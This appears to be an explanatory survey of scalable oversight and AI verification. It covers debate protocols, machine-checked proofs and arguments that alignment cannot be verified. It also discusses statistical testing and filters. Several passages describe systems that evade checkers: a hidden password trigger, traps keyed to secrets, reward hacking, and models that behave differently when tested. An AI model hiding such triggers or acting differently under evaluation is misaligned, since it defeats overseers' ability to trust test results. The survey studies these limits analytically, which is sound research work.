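Doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. Bob checks it step by step and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. For an argument of T steps, honest debaters need on the order of T log T time. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements. The judge's running time is proportional to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the human. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. These bounds require cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater that have not seen the rest of the debate.

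People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to uncertain judgements. In their example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study, claiming that 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with 75 per cent.

This version assumes that if the probability of a yes-answer to each question changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε. The number of human judgements then grows in proportion to K², so the protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. With the constants printed in the paper, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, although the computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants.

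The main limitation is that the debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that people could check by reading all of it. Such an argument may be too long to write out, so recursive debates like the one about primes are attractive.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the false subclaim. Alice splits a claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she predicts the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's successive estimates. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

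Suppose one of ten subclaims is false but neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the original claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and Alice earns little.

But Bob can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be ρ-stable. This means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are correlated. (The paper's first version defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error.) Their theorem for a debate of d rounds has two parts.

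- If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, then by being honest she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability that her answer is right, plus a small number η. Bob's strategy is a circuit with on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, each of which may consult Alice's strategy.

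The second part does not need stability, so an unstable argument may cause a correct answer to be rejected but does not help a false answer get accepted. The complexity is polynomial only if q is fixed. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 for q = 2 but about 11 billion for q = 10. Higher precision also increases the complexity. With ρ = 4 and d = 10, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only about one in four million. Ensuring that she answers at least 75 per cent of questions correctly requires η to be about 10^(−8), which makes the factor 1/η² about 7 × 10^15.

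*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces these estimates with a simpler rule. Suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most of 99 studies are sound and support it, and she lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which studies are flawed, and have at least a 17/66 chance (just over 1/4) of picking a false one.

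If Alice says that only 50 studies support the drug, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance falls to 1/50. The rule lets Bob object that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses. A linear program measures sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight and finding the smallest possible sum of weights, provided that every set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. For 66 supporting studies, each weight is 1/17 and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9, while for 50 studies the sum is 50.

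If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, Bob exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that probability is 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of exposing the false answer. Each run ends in one human judgement. A tree with 99 subclaims per step would have 970,299 questions at the bottom after three rounds. In this protocol, each side's best strategy is to play honestly whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against false answers holds only on average over questions.

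Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgements. For the same ρ and d and an error rate of 5 per cent, the bound is 58 judgements. A protocol that needs fewer would have to use information about human judgement beyond the answers people give.

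None of this helps with the argument that x has no factor in any range. That argument fails if the claim is false for even one range, so with two ranges per step ρ is 2, and 1,000 steps would require about 2^1000 runs. If x is prime, Alice needs a different argument, such as a written-out run of a fast primality test.

### Whether training finds the honest strategy

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from verdicts. It constructs problems that opposed debaters never learn to solve, although cooperating debaters would make only a constant number of mistakes.

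Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in standard online learning. For every constant d above 1, there is a problem on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to dk if the judge is wrong in k rounds. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels except in k rounds, the number of mistakes is about k for large k, provided the class of possible rules is simple enough to learn. The result concerns specially built problems, so it does not show that typical debates are this sensitive to wrong verdicts.

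Experiments give debate moderate support. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which human and AI judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser, who was assigned the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser was human, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes two earlier teams that reached different conclusions about debate using questions from the same reading test. The team that found a benefit pointed out that its debates were longer and that its judges could not read the story at all but could ask the debaters questions.

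*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate as a training method, with a weaker AI judge supervising a stronger model on mathematics problems. Debate reduced reward hacking and kept the judge's performance stable. But accuracy levelled off lower than with training on known correct answers, and debate training cost more. The paper also warns that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions, where no correct answer is available.

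### Proofs that a machine can check

If a requirement has a formal specification, the solver can supply a proof in a formal language, and a short program can check every step. This removes the need to trust the solver or hold a debate. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because the program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

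Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long, and people took months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a version that the AI model Claude wrote in 11 days in the proof language Lean. This version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, which is more than any person could read carefully, but a computer can check it.

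The same approach now works for some ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the proofs concern the compiled code, the form that computers run.

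Each proof shows that no bad input exists. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. In the worst case, a claim like this may have no short proof. But programmers usually write software so that they can explain why it works, and their explanations can guide a proof. The 123 libraries are good evidence that short enough proofs often exist in practice.

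The guarantees are also narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. The specification requires the test programs to finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their built-in checks. A library that unpacks compressed files could meet this specification and still return the wrong file, unless a built-in check catches the error. Ruling that out would require a specification of correct unpacking, which is feasible to write, but nobody has a comparable specification for giving good medical advice.

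### Judging work without a formal specification

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it, and compares this to the belief that NP is larger than P. He admits exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. But he expects the principle to hold for alignment research, and hopes AI systems can do that research while people, with AI assistance, evaluate it.

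Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can evaluate such research. Their benchmark, *TASTE*, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. These researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark keeps only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, human experts are estimated to agree with the labels only 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

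The comparison with software proofs is imperfect because Claude produced the proofs but only judged the proposals. The more important difference is how the work is checked. A proof checker gives the same result every time, and an accepted proof shows that the stated property holds. The labels in *TASTE* record which proposals experts prefer, and those proposals may still fail.

Some models are poor judges because they approve too much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell if research proposals are methodologically sound, using expert judgements as the reference. The older open model LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly identified all of the sound proposals but only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. A prompt telling it to be more critical raised the share of unsound proposals it identified to 55.6 per cent but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4 per cent.

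frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes handing over tasks with an easily verified numerical score, even to AI systems that people do not trust, so that researchers can spend more time on the rest. One task that is hard to score in this way is predicting whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models. Debate could break such a prediction into smaller claims, and the 2023 protocol could settle a disputed step by asking what share of experts accept it. But if the experts share a mistaken belief about how smarter models will behave, an honest debater who reports their views accurately will win with the wrong answer.

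## Arguments that alignment cannot be verified

Several papers argue that no procedure can verify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Their arguments combine four premises.

1. The system is highly expressive. It may be any computer program, or any neural network of a certain type.
2. The requirement covers every input the system could ever receive.
3. The checker is sound, complete and fast. It never approves a bad system, never rejects a good one, and always answers in polynomial time.
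4. The checker has to judge whatever system it receives, even one that somebody built to defeat it.

It has been proved that no checker can meet all of these conditions for arbitrary programs. The same is true for neural networks whose weights the checker can read, provided that P ≠ NP. The dispute is about how much these results imply in practice, because people who build AI systems can often avoid one of the premises.

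### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem of 1953 states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given semantic property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, such as never outputting a password, rather than on how the code is written, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program is harmless. To find out whether a program M halts on an input w, write a new program that ignores its own input and does two things:

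1. It runs M on w.
2. If that run ends, it does something harmful.

The new program is harmful exactly when M halts on w, so the checker could be used to determine whether M halts. For other properties, the second step depends on whether a program that runs forever without output has the property. If it does, the second step runs a program that lacks the property. If it doesn't, the second step runs one that has it.

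*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction to prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people on a given input. It concludes that containing a superintelligence is impossible in general, because its proposed controller has to predict harm before letting a program run. It also applies Rice's theorem itself, concluding that no algorithm can recognise every superintelligent program.

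The theorem about prediction is correct, but the conclusion about containment depends on this type of controller. A different controller could let the program run and intercept each action before it takes effect. Given the program above, it would let M run and block the harmful action if M ever finished, without determining whether M halts. It would still need to recognise harmful actions, which may be hard but is a separate problem. Großmann cites the theorem as a limit on monitoring systems while they run, although the proof concerns whole runs rather than single actions.

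Rice's theorem also does not rule out finding the right answer for a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss busy beavers, the Turing machines of a given size that write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify them for every size, but there are only finitely many machines of each size. When their paper appeared, nobody had settled the behaviour of about 40 five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

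### Hard verification and rare safe policies

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) instead uses complexity theory to argue that verifying a policy is coNP-complete if policies can compute any Boolean formula. The proof turns a formula with m variables into a policy with 2ᵐ possible inputs, which acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The proof is correct, but it adds little to the known result for ReLU networks.

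Yao also claims that the result covers practical error tolerances, such as one failure in a billion inputs, but the proof needs a tolerance below 1/2ᵐ because a formula may be false for only one input. With a tolerance of one in a billion, m can be at most 29, and a computer can try all 537 million inputs. For longer formulas, about three billion random tests would very probably expose any policy that exceeds the tolerance. Deciding whether a borderline policy exceeds the tolerance is still hard, but an inspector rarely needs that much precision.

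Yao also describes a policy with a trap that depends on a secret cryptographic key, and claims that detecting the trap would require breaking the cryptography. But the trap goes off on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing it. A trap that goes off on a single secret input would support the argument much better.

Yao claims that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights, just as a line takes up no area in a square. Yao defines a network's safety margin as the distance between its inputs and the nearest boundary where its behaviour changes, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao then argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. This is false for any network whose margin is larger than ε. The margin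 changes continuously with the weights, as Yao also states, so every small enough change leaves it above ε. Such a network therefore lies inside a ball of safe networks, which has positive volume.

For example, suppose a robot's speed is w times a sensor reading between 0 and 1, and the speed must never exceed 1. A robot with w = 0.9 is still safe if w changes by up to 0.1 in either direction. Yao's experiment also conflicts with the claim, which is meant to cover policies with a small tolerated error as well as perfect ones. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met a safety threshold of 0.01. If safe policies had measure zero, the sample would almost certainly have contained none.

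Some requirements do have measure zero, such as that two weights add up to exactly 1. This would be a serious problem if developers drew weights at random, but gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights in a direction that reduces the error. If the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and the step size is 1/8, each step halves the distance between the sum and 1. After 30 steps, that distance is about a billionth of what it was, so training can come as close to meeting the requirement as anyone needs, even if it never meets it exactly. Yao argues that training paths almost surely miss the safe set, but the proof assumes as axioms both that the set is thin and that training paths avoid thin sets.

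Measure also becomes uninformative when weights have finite precision. If a computer stores each weight in 16 bits, there are only finitely many possible networks, and any finite set of networks has measure zero, whether they are safe or not. Counting the networks is more useful. For example, if w₁ and w₂ can each be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, five of the 25 possible pairs add up to exactly 1.

Safe policies could be a tiny share of all policies without being hard to find. Yao calculates that if only one Boolean function of m bits is safe, it is one of 2^(2ᵐ) functions. Likewise, only one of the 2^1024 Boolean functions of ten bits computes whether most of the bits are 1, yet engineers can easily build a circuit for it.

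Yao's underlying idea does not depend on these proofs. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules a system should follow, but Yao argues that making the system safe would require examples covering all those rules. This is a good reason to doubt that training alone guarantees safety. It does not show that training must fail, because learners can generalise correctly from incomplete examples, as they already do on some tasks whose rules nobody can list.

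### Soundness, completeness and speed

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents alignment verification as a trilemma in which a checker can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. Reluplex lacks speed, bound propagation lacks completeness, and a checker that approves everything lacks soundness.

Agarwal bases the trilemma on two barriers. The first is that verification is known to be NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision belong with the NP-hard cases. The second is a lack of evidence, because a fast checker can try only a limited number of inputs and a bad system may behave exactly like a good one on all of them.

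Agarwal illustrates the lack of evidence with systems that output 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, where inputs range from 0 to 1. A system is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so tests outside that range cannot distinguish them. But an inspector who knows the requirement can distinguish them with one test, at input 0.05. An inspector who can read the system's parameters can compare θ with 0.05 directly.

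The proof therefore covers only checkers that are limited to observing the system's outputs. Agarwal claims that the two barriers are independent, so that no checker could be sound, complete and fast even if P equalled NP. This is wrong for checkers that can read a network's weights. If P equalled NP, such a checker could decide in polynomial time whether some input in a given region makes a ReLU network produce a forbidden output.

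The argument is sound when inspectors can only run the system, and it does not depend on whether P equals NP. A system might behave perfectly except when it receives one 64-bit password. A billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

Agarwal acknowledges that the components are well established. The paper combines them in a new way, but the claim that they are independent holds only if the checker cannot look inside the system.

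### Finite computers and systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers both unbounded and finite systems. For unbounded systems, it uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem as well as Rice's theorem. Gödel's theorem can make it impossible to prove even a single program harmless. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the axioms an inspector uses, and does something harmful if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless. But the inspector cannot prove this from those axioms, because the proof would also establish that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that this cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

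*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026) also uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably. However, a program can be unpredictable in most respects and still provably meet a particular requirement. For instance, a program whose last step deletes every digit from its output will never output a phone number in digits.

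For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order statement is true in every finite structure. The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a table of its tape at each step. The statement "this table is not a complete run that halts" is true of every finite table exactly when the machine never halts. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations.

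The paper grants that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one configuration, although this may be PSPACE-hard. That is often enough for an inspector, because each robot runs on a particular computer. People can also prove some statements for all sizes at once, for example by induction.

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. A fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next, and the question is whether the two versions are either both safe or both unsafe. If the rule depends only on what the program does, this is a semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies. The paper concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is. On this view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

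One of the paper's own examples shows that this conclusion does not follow. In it, a program has the required property if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version therefore never has the property, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

For some other rules, the question is undecidable. Suppose the next version runs the current one on input 1 and does something harmful if that run ends. Predicting whether the next version is harmless then requires solving the halting problem, even if the current version is known to be harmless.

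The result thus depends on which changes the system can make to itself. A delivery robot that rewrites its route planner every night but cannot alter its shield can keep its safety guarantee, even though its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting changes in this way avoids the theorem but somewhat limits self-improvement.

The paper also argues that having one AI supervise another does not help, because a supervisor able to verify a general AI would itself be just as hard to verify. But if the supervised system supplies proofs, the supervisor can be a short, fixed proof checker.

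Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems describes an unsafe system that passes every check forever because it behaves badly on every input except those the checker will try. The proof requires those inputs to be known in advance, so a checker that picked inputs at random from a large range would almost certainly catch the system immediately.

### Choosing a system that can be checked

Großmann's position paper cites Yao, Agarwal, and Alfonseca and colleagues to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, but proves no new theorem. Großmann argues only that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment conditions, and accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The paper also cites proofs that filtering harmful content can be computationally intractable for some language models. Großmann defends using worst-case results on the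 grounds that a general guarantee must also cover rare and difficult cases.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply that builders can start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This produces infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction, so builders do not need a checker for arbitrary systems.

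One such construction puts a filter around a model. A judge program decides whether each output is acceptable for the given input, and the filter replaces any unacceptable output with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, and nobody has to verify the model. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is defining the judge. A judge that evaluates outputs one at a time may also miss harm that results from many outputs together.

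The model has to halt, or the judge has nothing to examine. An AI agent that calls a model in a loop may never stop, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with time from the agent's reward. This would encourage the agent to stop, but only the counter guarantees that it will.

Guaranteed halting does not always make other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and does something harmful if M halts within that time. This program halts on every input, but it is harmless for every n only if M never halts, so deciding whether it is harmless is as hard as the halting problem. If inputs are limited to L bits, an inspector can try all 2ᴸ of them, which is feasible for L = 20 but not for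 L = 300.

The table shows how the choice of system changes the difficulty of certifying that no input leads to a forbidden output.

| System | Inputs covered | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any program with unlimited memory | Even a single input | Undecidable |
| Any program that always halts | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any ReLU network | Every point in a region | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs | Every point in a region | In P |
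| Any model that always halts, inside a correct filter | Unlimited | The model needs no check |

Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for superintelligence, arguing that developers would write it in a general-purpose language and that its input would be the state of the world. Programmers write verified software in general-purpose languages, so the choice of language does not rule out verification. The open-ended input is a bigger problem. A proof about what happens in the world needs a model of the world, and Großmann points out that the guarantee then depends on that model's accuracy.

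### Rejecting some good systems

A checker can be sound and fast if it may reject some good systems. A checker that rejects everything would be sound and fast, so a useful one must also approve some systems people want to use. Many programming languages have such checkers, which reject any program that appears to store text in a variable meant for numbers, even if the faulty line would never run. Programmers accept this because they can usually rewrite the line. A builder needs only one useful program that passes, even though Rice's theorem implies that every sound checker will fail to approve some good programs.

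Rejecting a finished neural network causes more trouble, because the builder may have to retrain it. In one of Agarwal's experiments, a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units was supposed to output at least 0.5 for every input in a square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49 per cent of the area, but not for one with 64 per cent.

A complete check would be quick in this case. The 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, so the check would need at most 529 linear programs. It might find a real violation, since the network's accuracy on a grid of points was only 95 per cent.

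### Statistical guarantees

Inspectors can also replace certainty with a statistical guarantee. Suppose an inspector runs three million independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were one in a million or higher, the probability of this result would be at most

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000 ≈ 0.0498.

The inspector can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. In general, n tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n. If one test fails, the inspector needs about 4.7 million tests in total to reach the same conclusion. These numbers do not depend on the size of the system or on whether anybody understands how it works.

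A test that requires three million runs without a failure can wrongly pass a system or wrongly reject one, although Agarwal describes statistical testing as complete but not sound. A system that fails once in a million runs has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. A system that fails once in two million runs meets the standard but has only a 22 per cent chance of passing.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the inspector recognises every failure. Three million slight variations on a thousand prompts provide much less evidence than three million independent prompts. If the inspector notices only half of all failures, the calculation requires six million tests.

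The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of inputs in the tests. A system with an overall failure rate of one in a million can still fail 1 per cent of the time in a situation that comes up in one test out of 10,000. If that situation makes up a tenth of real use, the system could fail once in every thousand runs, a thousand times more often than in the tests. If no input is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the rate in the tests. This limit doesn't help against attackers, who can keep using any input that causes a failure.

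A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which language models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after they were fine-tuned on texts describing evaluation procedures. Even if such a model passes every test, the results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Even a very low failure rate can add up to many failures. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. To support a claim that the rate is that low, an inspector would need about three billion tests without a failure, which would take about 35 days at the same speed. If the developer then updates the model, the inspector has to repeat the tests, because the old results no longer guarantee anything about the new version.
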